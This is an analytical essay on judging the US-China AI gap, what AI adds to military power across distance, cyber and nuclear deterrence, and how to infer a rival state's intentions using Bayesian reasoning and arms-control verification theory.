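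The lead that OpenAI had described to officials was not far wrong either. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, about four months before R1, and had announced o3 by January. A four-month gap falls within the range in the illustration, between a rival as efficient as the leader and one three times more efficient. Officials who knew roughly how many chips China had, and allowed for that much uncertainty about efficiency, would have had no reason to be astonished by R1. They could have made such an estimate because DeepSeek published its research as it went along, which is why Institutional Investor argued that R1 should not have caught anyone off guard.

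Compute's record since then is a better test of its value as an indicator. According to Epoch's customs figures, the United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China. With equal efficiency, the illustration's formula converts that ratio into a lag of just under 9 months. CAISI measured a lag of 8 months in May 2026, and the other tests found somewhat shorter ones. The match is partly luck, because national totals are only a rough proxy for what individual laboratories have and the growth rate is assumed, but a poor indicator would have missed by more. The claim about DeepSeek is still partly right, since R1 showed that a company could get much closer to the frontier than its hardware alone suggested, and Kimi K2.5 later seemed to show the same thing. Analysts should therefore give more weight to the efficient end of the range and read the rival's research papers as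 carefully as its customs data.

### Stating a range

An American analyst could combine these methods to estimate how far China lags. The compute ratio gives a lag of about 9 months, or between 4 and 14 months if the efficiency assumption could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Tests of released models narrow the range to between 4 and 8 months, which suggests that the best Chinese developers have been at least as efficient as the American ones. If American companies hold their models back for four months and Chinese companies publish theirs at once, the lag between the two sides' best models is 8 to 12 months. If Chinese companies hold theirs back instead, it could be close to zero. No public evidence rules out either case, so the analyst should report the measured range and the adjustment for unreleased models separately, and date both. The dates matter because the capacity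 of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

An analyst in Beijing would make the same calculation from different evidence. American compute is comparatively easy to estimate, because American companies announce their data centres and some disclose their power capacity. Testing American models is harder, because the best ones are closed and their public versions have safeguards that block some dangerous requests. UK AISI and CAISI had those safeguards switched off for the American models in their Kimi K3 comparison, but a Chinese institute is unlikely to be offered the same arrangement. If an American model refuses to write an attack on a piece of software, the analyst cannot easily tell whether the model is unable to write it or is only blocked from doing so. The analyst would therefore have to give a much wider range for cyber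 operations than for mathematics.

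## Working out what that AI adds to military power

A model adds to military power only after an armed force has connected it to sensors and weapons, trained people to use it, and brought those weapons within reach of an enemy. Any of these steps can take longer than building the model did. Even if a rival's best released models are only a few months behind, that gap does not show what the rival could do in a war. An analyst therefore has to start from a particular military task and ask what it requires besides the model.

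### From a model to a military task

One worry among American planners is that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), could find and sink US warships in the western Pacific. The PLA would first need sensors to find them. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, his April 2026 statement to Congress as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Adams counted over 500 Chinese satellites with optical, radar or radio sensors and judged that they make it easier for China to detect aircraft carriers.

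Satellites produce more images than people can inspect, and AI can help by picking out likely ships and matching them with radio signals. Engineers need examples to train this software, and the PLA has plenty of pictures of American carriers in peacetime but none of carriers jamming sensors and hiding among decoys in a war. The carrier's location then has to reach a missile unit quickly, because at 30 knots the ship moves about 55 kilometres in an hour. The missile also has to get past the ship's defences.

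Suppose, with invented figures, that the PLA finds a ship half the time, gets its location to a missile unit quickly enough in 60% of those cases, and hits with half its shots. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. If AI made detection perfect and changed nothing else, the chance would rise to 30%. Further gains would have to come from communications or missiles, so an analyst could not tell from the software's quality alone how dangerous the PLA had become.

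The quality of a country's best models also matters more for some tasks than for others. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that AI guidance had raised the hit rate of some Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The software steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight, when Russian jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. It runs on a small chip inside the drone and has little in common with a frontier model, so a country a year behind the frontier could build it just as well. Model quality matters more in cyber operations, because a better model can find flaws that a weaker model misses.

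### Whether an armed force can adopt it

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some states adopt a new way of fighting while others that know just as much about it do not. He argued that adoption depends on how much the innovation costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. The Royal Navy built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies reorganised more around them. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet the Provisional IRA, an established group with its own methods and experts, never adopted it, while many younger groups did.

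Horowitz called the capacity to reorganise "organisational capital". He estimated it from how much a force spends on experiments, how broadly it defines its purpose, and how old it is, since people in old organisations have more to lose from change. When an innovation requires a lot of both money and reorganisation, few states adopt it and the first adopters keep their advantage longer.

AI costs an armed force less than a fleet of carriers, because companies pay for most of the training and some publish the results. Reorganisation is probably a greater obstacle than cost. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon imagines an AI that has brilliant ideas for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and settle disputes between departments. The armed forces would then have to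 make thousands more decisions about how to train with the drones and use them.

The theory does not lead to a simple conclusion about the PLA. In October 2025, according to Adams, China's defence ministry announced the removal of nine military leaders, including a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Officers who fear for their careers may not report that a new system is failing. But a purge also removes people who could have resisted change, and in 2024 the PLA placed its cyber and information forces directly under its top command. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear risk, identifies the difficulty of fully testing AI for critical systems as a key obstacle to adoption in the United States.

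Critics think Horowitz left out some of what adoption requires. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that a state with money, spies and a willing general staff may still lack the engineering experience to copy them. For AI, the objection applies to everything around the model, such as satellite networks, since a foreign army can download an open-weight model in an afternoon. Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on how widely a general-purpose technology spreads through an economy, which depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers.

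In practice, organisational capital is hard to measure before a war, and a war can change it. The Russian army of 2022 was old, hierarchical and slow to experiment, so the theory would have predicted slow adoption of drones. But by 2025 Russia had created a separate branch for uncrewed systems. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reported in its annual threat assessment that both sides in Ukraine now devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks. An analyst can use Horowitz's criteria to judge what the PLA could do with AI at the start of a war, but should trust them less for the war's second year.

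### What is known about China's military AI

Much of the official American evidence on the PLA's use of AI describes 2024. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Department of War's annual report to Congress, came out in December 2025. In its summary, the department warned that China continues to accelerate its development of military AI, but the examples in later chapters are less alarming. At the 2024 air show in Zhuhai, Chinese companies advertised drone swarms and uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside fighters. The department judged their AI features either "aspirational" or modest and narrow. The uncrewed systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

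Air shows are unreliable evidence of a country's military capabilities because exhibitors exaggerate to win customers and governments keep their most sensitive weapons at home. The Department of War had better evidence from exercises and cyber operations. AI and uncrewed systems appeared increasingly often in the exercises, and hackers linked to the Chinese state were already using AI to survey networks, deceive people and refine their commands. The department also found that the PLA was still working out its doctrine for "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for fighting with AI built into the whole force.

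The two official assessments from 2026 add little detail. In March the U.S. Intelligence Community called China the most capable competitor in AI. The AI chapter of its assessment lists targeting, weapons design, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles as military uses, without attributing any of them to the PLA. Elsewhere it judged that the PLA was making "steady but uneven progress" on the capabilities it would use against Taiwan. In April Adams said that China's leaders probably remained unsure whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States. A largely favourable review in The National Interest (2026) criticised the March assessment for hedging on current cyber operations and on the most likely scenario for Taiwan. Both assessments are public, so the agencies may know a good deal that they left out.

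Procurement records suggest wide demand for AI in the PLA. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied 343 AI contracts that the PLA signed in 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, less than 1% of China's announced defence budget. CSET later collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024, and the winners included many smaller private firms as well as the big state arms manufacturers. In October 2025 Reuters reported on about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, whose R1 model had come out in January.

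The tenders show that within months PLA units were looking for ways to use a new model, but not that any unit can fight with one. A contract may pay for a trial that fails, and the PLA does not publish its secret purchases. The procurement studies and the Pentagon's report are compatible if the PLA is buying AI for many purposes but has so far put little of it to demanding use. That was a reasonable reading for 2024. Chinese models have improved a great deal since, so an analyst in late 2026 should treat it as an outdated minimum for the PLA's use of AI.

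The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so the battlefield evidence comes from other armed forces. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army disputed this account and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. Gaza is small and next to Israel, whose intelligence services had watched it for years and whose aircraft met almost no resistance. The case shows how quickly software can generate targets under those conditions, which the PLA would not have against an American fleet.

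A Chinese analyst has more evidence to work with when assessing the United States. CSET described in 2024 how an American army corps had used Maven, a targeting system, in exercises. About 20 people did work comparable to that of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises tend to make new equipment look better than it is, but the corps had at least tested the software repeatedly with real units. On the public evidence, the American lead in military use of AI looks larger than its lead in models. Beijing has reason to worry about this lead in military use, even if Washington is more concerned about the models.

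### Distance and water

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that a state's strength declines with distance from home. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. In the simplest case, a state with strength *h* at home has strength *h* − *kx* at distance *x*, where *k* is the loss per unit of distance.

Suppose an attacker has a strength of 100 at home and loses 20 for every 1,000 kilometres it travels, while the defender has a strength of 50 at home. The attacker's reach, the furthest distance at which it can match the defender, is 2,500 kilometres. If AI made the attacker's factories and staff more productive and raised its home strength to 120, its reach would grow to 3,500 kilometres. If AI instead improved supply planning and cut the loss per 1,000 kilometres to 16, the reach would be about 3,100. But if the defender used AI to find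 and sink supply ships, raising the attacker's loss to 30, the reach would shrink to about 1,700. Military strength can't really be reduced to a single number, but the example shows why an analyst has to ask who would use the AI and for what.

Long-range missiles and aircraft reduce how much military strength declines with distance, as Boulding recognised, and so do bases abroad. The United States is strong near China because it has forces in Japan and Guam, but those forces are also its most exposed to attack.

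Water makes the decline steeper for armies, an effect Mearsheimer calls "the stopping power of water". An army at sea has to travel in a limited number of ships, which an enemy can sink, and then land on a defended coast with whatever survives. Navies and air forces can bombard across an ocean, but in his view only armies conquer territory. The Allies did land in Normandy in 1944, but they controlled the air, and most of the German army was fighting in the east.

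The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Missiles cross it in minutes, while a transport ship at 15 knots would take almost five hours. By Adams's figures, the PLA has about 900 short-range, 1,300 medium-range and 550 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, and 300 ground-launched cruise missiles. Roughly all 3,050 could reach Taiwan, though some carry nuclear warheads. Guam is around 3,000 kilometres from China, and the Department of War's range figures suggest that only the 550 intermediate-range missiles of these could reach it from the mainland. To hit most of the continental United States, China would need its 400 intercontinental missiles, most of which are nuclear.

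The same targeting system would add very different amounts of military power in different places. In an invented example, AI doubles the number of targets an armed force can locate from 40 a day to 80, but the force can attack only as many as it has weapons within range.

| Where the enemy is | Weapons within range, per day | Share that hit | Hits per day without AI | Hits per day with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
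| Across a land border | 100 | 70% | 28 | 56 |
| Across a strait | 50 | 50% | 20 | 25 |
| Across an ocean | 5 | 50% | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

Across a land border, artillery and cheap drones can strike nearly everything the software finds, so the number of hits doubles. Across a strait, the force soon runs out of weapons with enough range, although it can choose better targets for those it has. Across an ocean, finding more targets does not help, because those within reach would mostly be bases, ports and power stations, which can be found without AI.

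The same software is worth more to the defender when the attacker has to cross a strait. An invasion fleet cannot dig in or hide among buildings, and Taiwan could fire at it with mobile missiles and short-range drones. Taiwan's situation would be closer to the first row of the table. China's best response would be to use its own targeting software to destroy the launchers before the fleet sailed, so Taiwan's advantage would depend largely on how well it hid them. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, Chinese officials recognise that an invasion would be extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure. A blockade would need no landing, and software that tracks merchant ships could help China enforce it more tightly. American planners who look only at an invasion could therefore underestimate what AI adds to China's military power.

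### Cyber operations, chip factories and data centres

Distance hardly limits cyberattacks. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Adams links to the Chinese state, has been breaking into the networks of American infrastructure organisations since at least 2019, probably so that it can disrupt essential services in a crisis. Better AI could help such groups find ways in faster and work on more targets at once.

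Cyber operations are still only a partial exception to the rule that distance limits military power. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects that if the United States intervened over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. A two-week delay at Californian ports would matter a great deal if the PLA could win in that time, which it can hope to do only because Taiwan is close to China. A similar delay would be of little use to a state with no army near the disputed territory. Defenders would also have AI to find and repair software flaws.

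Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that American companies design. This gives the United States and Taiwan power over who gets the chips, but it also puts the supply within range of thousands of Chinese missiles. China has depended on the same factories. The Department of War reported that Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million AI chip dies, the core pieces of silicon, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

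A war that closed the factories would affect military power gradually, because the chips already in use would keep working. If a country's AI hardware had been growing fivefold a year and deliveries stopped, after twelve months it would have a fifth of the amount it had expected. China makes more of its own chips and would lose less of its planned growth, though it has a much smaller stock. The United States therefore has more to lose from a long interruption, and Chinese officials can see that. New factories in Arizona reduce American exposure but do not yet remove it.

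Data centres are large, fixed and easy to see from space. Oceans keep hostile armies far from the biggest American sites, but distance protects them less than it used to. In 2025 Ukrainian agents smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields, and a data centre's cooling equipment is no better protected than a parked aircraft. American companies are also building large data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In spring 2026 Iran and its allies carried out weeks of attacks on American and Israeli targets, including some in the Gulf states, as Adams told Congress. Armed forces also need to reach their computers during a fight. If an enemy jams a ship's satellite links, the ship can't use a model in a distant data centre and needs a smaller one on board.

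### Attack and defence on the battlefield

Recent wars do not settle whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Azerbaijan used drones to help retake territory in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and Ukraine has used them to hold back a larger army. Fearon cites both cases and guesses that AI will favour the defender in conventional war once more than one state has it. Attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can stay under cover, so better sensors and more accurate weapons should do more harm to the attackers. He sees no reason why these improvements would help the attackers' covering fire more than the fire aimed at their troops.

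He also expects cyber operations to make governments more cautious. If a missile fails in a test, its owner may not know whether a part broke or an enemy got into the software. A commander who doubts his own equipment will hesitate to begin a complicated attack, and if both sides have such doubts, war becomes a little less likely.

Both arguments depend on rough equality between the two sides. Azerbaijan succeeded against an opponent poorly prepared for drones. Fearon accepts that one side could gain a lot, at least for a time, if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other's communications. He also thinks better targeting could help China knock out American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Defenders can respond with mobile launchers, submarines and spare communications, but these take time to build. The most dangerous period may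 therefore come after one side has fielded a new system and before the other has adjusted.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines the competitions between hiding and finding, quantity and quality, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. It recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI to field large numbers of weapons, deceive opponents, decentralise command and make their networks more resilient to cyberattack. An armed force would have little reason to invest in deception if AI were about to make everything visible. Large numbers of cheap weapons could help either side, but they favour the country with more factories, and China has a great many. Fearon suggests that AI's most important military effect may come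 from a country using it to make arms production far more efficient.

If AI favours the defender, the security dilemma eases somewhat, but a rival's intentions remain just as hard to read. The same targeting software can direct fire at an invasion fleet or at the coastal batteries defending against it, and a foreign observer cannot tell from the code which use is intended.

### Could AI give one state a decisive strategic advantage?

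Some writers expect far more than better targeting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a state might find every enemy submarine and mobile launcher, build reliable missile defences, or paralyse a rival's command systems. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

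The main obstacle is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon uses this example to argue that wealth and conventional strength no longer decide whether one country can conquer another. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. Conflict between nuclear powers, he writes, is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AI would change this only if it made a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence possible, and he thinks it will do neither.

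His case against a disarming strike begins with the number of weapons the attacker must destroy. Suppose a country has 100 hidden nuclear weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each weapon. Adams puts China's stockpile at more than 600 operational warheads and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Many of these share a missile, a submarine or a base, so the attacker would have fewer targets than warheads, but one surviving submarine could still destroy several cities.

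The target country can also make the attacker's task harder at modest expense. It can build decoys, so that the attacker has to examine and perhaps strike many false launchers for every real one. It can also move its launchers at random. If a commander picks the next hiding place by tossing a coin in private, no machine, however intelligent, can predict the result, because the information does not exist until the coin lands. AI could still find the launcher afterwards, so the country also has to conceal its launchers or move them often.

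Fearon's most persuasive argument is that nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on a real nuclear arsenal, with thousands of sensors, missiles and people working together against an enemy who is trying to deceive them. The attacker could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about things it could not observe. If an AI estimated the chance of success at 99.9%, a leader would have no way to check the figure and would be reckless to stake his own cities on it. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further and argues that some of the tracking problems are too hard for any physically possible computer.

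Missile defence has similar problems. An enemy can overwhelm it with decoys and manoeuvring missiles, or avoid it by hiding small nuclear devices in the defender's country. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield could stop, apparently in part because it was worried about American defences.

One objection is that the failures in a first strike might not be independent. An attacker who disabled the enemy's command network would not have to find 100 weapons separately, and the multiplication above would no longer apply. Fearon answers that states can isolate their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and that damage to communications is usually temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. This answer is reasonable for a state that has prepared, but less reassuring if the state is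 mistaken about its preparations.

Others point out that nuclear forces are already harder to hide than they were. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017, before large language models were available, that better sensors and more accurate weapons had made these forces more vulnerable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how AI could take this further. Drones could watch mobile launchers, software could combine many sources of intelligence almost in real time, and seabed sensors could warn of submarines passing through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A state with a few launchers and one or two submarines at sea has much more to fear from this than Russia does.

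Fearon's argument in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" also applies only to the conquest of nuclear powers. Taiwan and Japan have no nuclear weapons, and their protection depends on how much risk the United States would run for them. A large lead in AI could therefore give a state great power over non-nuclear countries and in disputes that nuclear powers do not regard as vital. That would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires power over all rivals.

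Defenders of the larger claim can reply that superintelligence would think of something no human has. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he doubts that such possibilities can guide policy, because people can imagine endless threats of this kind and cannot prepare for them. Analysts can still assess the physical side of the problem. Even a perfect plan would require large numbers of sensors, missiles and interceptors, unless it relied entirely on software. A rival would probably see some of this hardware being built and have time to respond.

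The evidence therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a state could be justifiably confident in a disarming strike, but weaker reason to doubt that its rivals would fear one. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that states less confident in their second strike are more likely to automate their nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

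Something similar is already happening with missile defence. The United States has not yet built Golden Dome, its planned national shield, and Fearon thinks no such shield could be perfect. Even so, the U.S. Intelligence Community judges that Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome will make Washington more willing to start military action against China in a crisis.

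## Inferring a rival's intentions

Chinese officials who worry about the Golden Dome missile shield fear what an American president might do under its protection. The shield would matter much less to them if they were sure that Washington had no wish to use force against China. Similarly, an analyst who has estimated the strength of a rival's AI programme still has to judge what the rival's government wants it for.

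*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's study of how governments have judged rivals' intentions, distinguishes expansionist, opportunistic and status quo states. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like to do so but holds back when it expects heavy losses. Officials often argue about whether a rival is expansionist or opportunistic, because both kinds of state will expand when they expect to lose little by it.

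### What each kind of evidence is worth

A government that plans to attack its neighbours will usually claim to be peaceful, so peaceful declarations are weak evidence. Hostile declarations deserve more weight, because a state with aggressive plans often gains little by announcing them. In April 1934 Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, urged his colleagues to listen to what the Germans were saying. By the middle of that year he had concluded from Hitler's writings, German broadcasts and the militarisation of German society that Hitler meant to revise the borders of Eastern Europe soon. Vansittart was right years before most of the Cabinet. But his method seems more reliable in hindsight than it is, since politicians also make threats to please audiences at home, many of which they never carry out.

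Military doctrine is harder to fake than a speech, because officers have to train by it. But it describes how a state would fight, not whether it wants to. The French offensive of 1799, for instance, had a defensive aim.

Force structure is better evidence of intent when a weapon suits few purposes. A large fleet of landing ships is hard to explain as coastal defence, while a mobile missile launcher fits almost any strategy. Spending is even more ambiguous, since a frightened state and an ambitious one may both raise their budgets. Ronald Reagan often said that mistrust leads nations to arm, rather than the reverse.

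Past conduct seems to be more reliable evidence of intent because the state has already borne the consequences, but observers can get even the facts wrong. In 1979, reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused near panic in Washington until officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962.

A state's treatment of its neighbours can be the best evidence of its intentions, though it may take several episodes to become conclusive. German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936 and Austria in March 1938, and Germany took the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, that autumn. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed Hitler was trying to unite all Germans in one state, but all three moves were also consistent with an attempt to dominate Europe. In March 1939 Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, where most people were not German,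 so Chamberlain's explanation no longer fitted. British ministers changed their minds within days. They learned more from this move than from the earlier ones because a Germany with limited aims would not have made it.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out which evidence governments used to judge a rival's intentions. She studied American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany. Some theories predict that observers will judge a rival by its military capabilities, and others by costly behaviour such as invasions, withdrawals and treaties. Her own theory is that leaders trust vivid, personal information and whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, which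 is usually the rival's weapons.

The Soviet Union was building up its forces throughout Carter's presidency, but neither he nor his two main advisers gave the build-up as their reason for thinking Soviet aims were hostile or limited. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, without mentioning military capabilities. Brzezinski saw Soviet support for Ethiopia as part of a larger plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet government was exploiting opportunities.

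Carter stayed closer to Vance's view until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. It was a large and costly act, but Carter also took it personally, because he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and thought they had reached an honest understanding. Vance did not feel betrayed, and he still believed that the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

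Reagan's personal impressions led him the other way. He met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. He was impressed when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union, though this demanded very little of Moscow. He also gave weight to steps that demanded much more, above all the withdrawal from Afghanistan. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was not persuaded by any of this. American intelligence agencies, which had been tracking Soviet weapons, did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan did. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

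After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote that he had the impression of a man who would keep his word. Britain's Chiefs of Staff relied on counts of German forces. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

With hindsight, neither leaders' personal impressions nor intelligence agencies' weapons counts look like a dependable guide to a rival's intentions, although Yarhi-Milo did not set out to judge who was right. Reagan's trust in his own impressions served him well, but Chamberlain's was disastrous. The agencies that counted weapons expected war too late in the 1930s and kept expecting aggression for too long in the 1980s.

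Her evidence covers only Western democracies judging non-democratic rivals, because the other side's archives are not open enough, so nobody has tested the pattern on Beijing in this way. The Chiefs of Staff may also have kept to numbers partly because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job. Even so, the pattern fits what practitioners say about themselves. George Tenet, who once headed American intelligence, said that American intelligence was always better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that a leader's intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports.

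For AI, this suggests that an intelligence service that has learned to count chips will be tempted to infer a rival's ambitions from the count, while a president who has met Xi Jinping may ignore the count and trust his own impression. Yarhi-Milo also noticed that Cold War analysts reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities and then using those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. An analyst could easily do the same with AI by assuming that a hostile China must be hiding military models, then citing those supposed models as evidence of hostility.

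### How far one observation should change the estimate

An analyst can be more careful by asking how likely an observation would be if the rival were revisionist, and how likely if it were not. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a new estimate. If *p* is the probability that the rival is revisionist before the observation, *a* is the chance that a revisionist state would act this way, and *b* is the chance that a status quo state would, the new probability is

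*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival is revisionist at 30%, and the rival then builds an enormous AI data centre. The analyst thinks that 90% of revisionist states in the rival's position would build one, and so would 80% of status quo states. The new estimate is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%, so the analyst has learned almost nothing about the rival's aims, even if the data centre cost billions of dollars.

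Suppose instead that the rival had accepted foreign inspections of its data centres, which 10% of revisionist states and 50% of status quo states would do. The estimate then falls from 30% to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.35), or about 8%.

| What the rival does | Revisionist states that would do it | Status quo states that would do it | Chance it is revisionist, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a large data centre | 90% | 80% | 33% |
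| Accepts inspections | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| Refuses inspections | 90% | 50% | 44% |

The difference between the two percentages matters much more than the size of the investment. A status quo state has many reasons to build AI: economic growth, medical research, prestige, and fear of depending on someone else's models. Its companies may build data centres for profit without asking what the government wants. A revisionist state has all these reasons and a few more, so the two percentages are bound to be close.

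Counting the same clue repeatedly makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the rival built ten data centres, a single decision to invest in AI would probably explain all ten, so the last nine would add little to the first. An analyst who treated each one as separate evidence would raise the estimate from 30% to 58%.

The percentages are debatable judgements, since nobody has statistics on how many revisionist states accept inspections. Weinberger did not deny that Gorbachev had conceded a great deal, but he thought a Soviet Union with aggressive long-term plans might have made the same concessions. An analyst who shared that suspicion might say that 45% of revisionist states would accept inspections, expecting to cheat. Acceptance would then lower the estimate only from 30% to 28%.

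This complicates Yarhi-Milo's contrast between the leaders she studied and Bayesian ones. She points out that in Bayesian models contrary evidence always changes beliefs, or at least confidence in them, while some of her leaders did not change theirs at all. But someone who sincerely thinks either kind of state is equally likely to take an action should not change their beliefs when the rival takes it. An unchanged belief therefore does not prove bias on its own. It is more suspicious when an official decides that an action was meaningless only after the rival has taken it. An analyst can guard against this by writing down in advance the percentage chance that each kind of state would take the action.

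### Why civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart

A data centre would be a better clue to a rival's intentions if outsiders could see whether it served hospitals or missile units. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why they are unlikely to be able to. It assesses 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them, which it calls integration. Integration affects what an inspector might learn by accident.

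Long-range missiles in silos are easy to tell from space rockets and have few other uses, so the superpowers could limit them without much trouble over verification. Warships are more deeply tied into the economy, so inspectors in a shipyard might see a great deal besides the ship they came for. But warships are easy to recognise by their heavy guns and armour, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspections. By contrast, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. Governments have accepted this because an inspector at a reactor learns little about their tanks or aircraft.

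A net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for catching satellites, and space systems serve so many military and civilian purposes that an inspector might learn far too much. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk of disclosure. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of ambiguous technology and revealing inspections a "dead zone" for arms control, and found almost no agreements on technologies in it.

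They expect AI to fall into the same zone. Any sign that a system is for military use is likely to be deep in its code, and a government that let foreigners inspect the code might also expose weapons, intelligence methods and its companies' trade secrets. This is a forecast, since their historical cases do not cover AI, and they accept that politics also affects whether states reach agreement. Their reasoning about inspections is still convincing, and it changes the Bayesian example.

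If status quo states also fear espionage, few will accept inspections. Suppose that only 5% of status quo states and 1% of revisionist ones would agree. Acceptance would still lower the estimated probability that the rival is revisionist from 30% to 8%, because status quo states remain five times as likely to accept. But refusal would now raise it only to 31%, compared with 44% before. Analysts are therefore mistaken to treat a refusal to open AI laboratories as a sign of guilt, especially when their own government would also refuse.

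*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the idea to foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. GPT here stands for "general-purpose technology". Hickey, who wrote the paper while at OpenAI, argues that these models make it easy to turn a civilian capability into a military one, and that the ambiguity arises at four points.

The first stage is the inputs: data, algorithms and compute. A computer that simulates the climate can also simulate a military campaign. He thinks compute still offers the best chance of distinguishing civilian from military uses at this stage. The second stage is the trained model, which may be able to help doctors with diagnoses and army medics with battlefield triage. The third is the products developers build on the model. An army can adapt a customer-service chatbot for psychological operations. The last stage is deployment, where outsiders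 can observe more, such as which customers a company accepts, which uses it forbids, and how long conversion to military use would take.

Hickey's argument is stronger for the model than for the armed force that uses it. A model may be easy to convert to military use, but the satellites, missiles and trained crews around it take years to build up and have fewer civilian uses. An analyst judging intent would therefore learn more from the exercises and equipment around a model than from the model itself. Cyber operations are the main exception, because they need so little beyond the model. AI may also help the analyst, as Hickey suggests, by sorting through far more procurement notices and satellite images than people could review, though a rival can use AI to produce convincing false ones.

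### Signals that a hostile state would not copy

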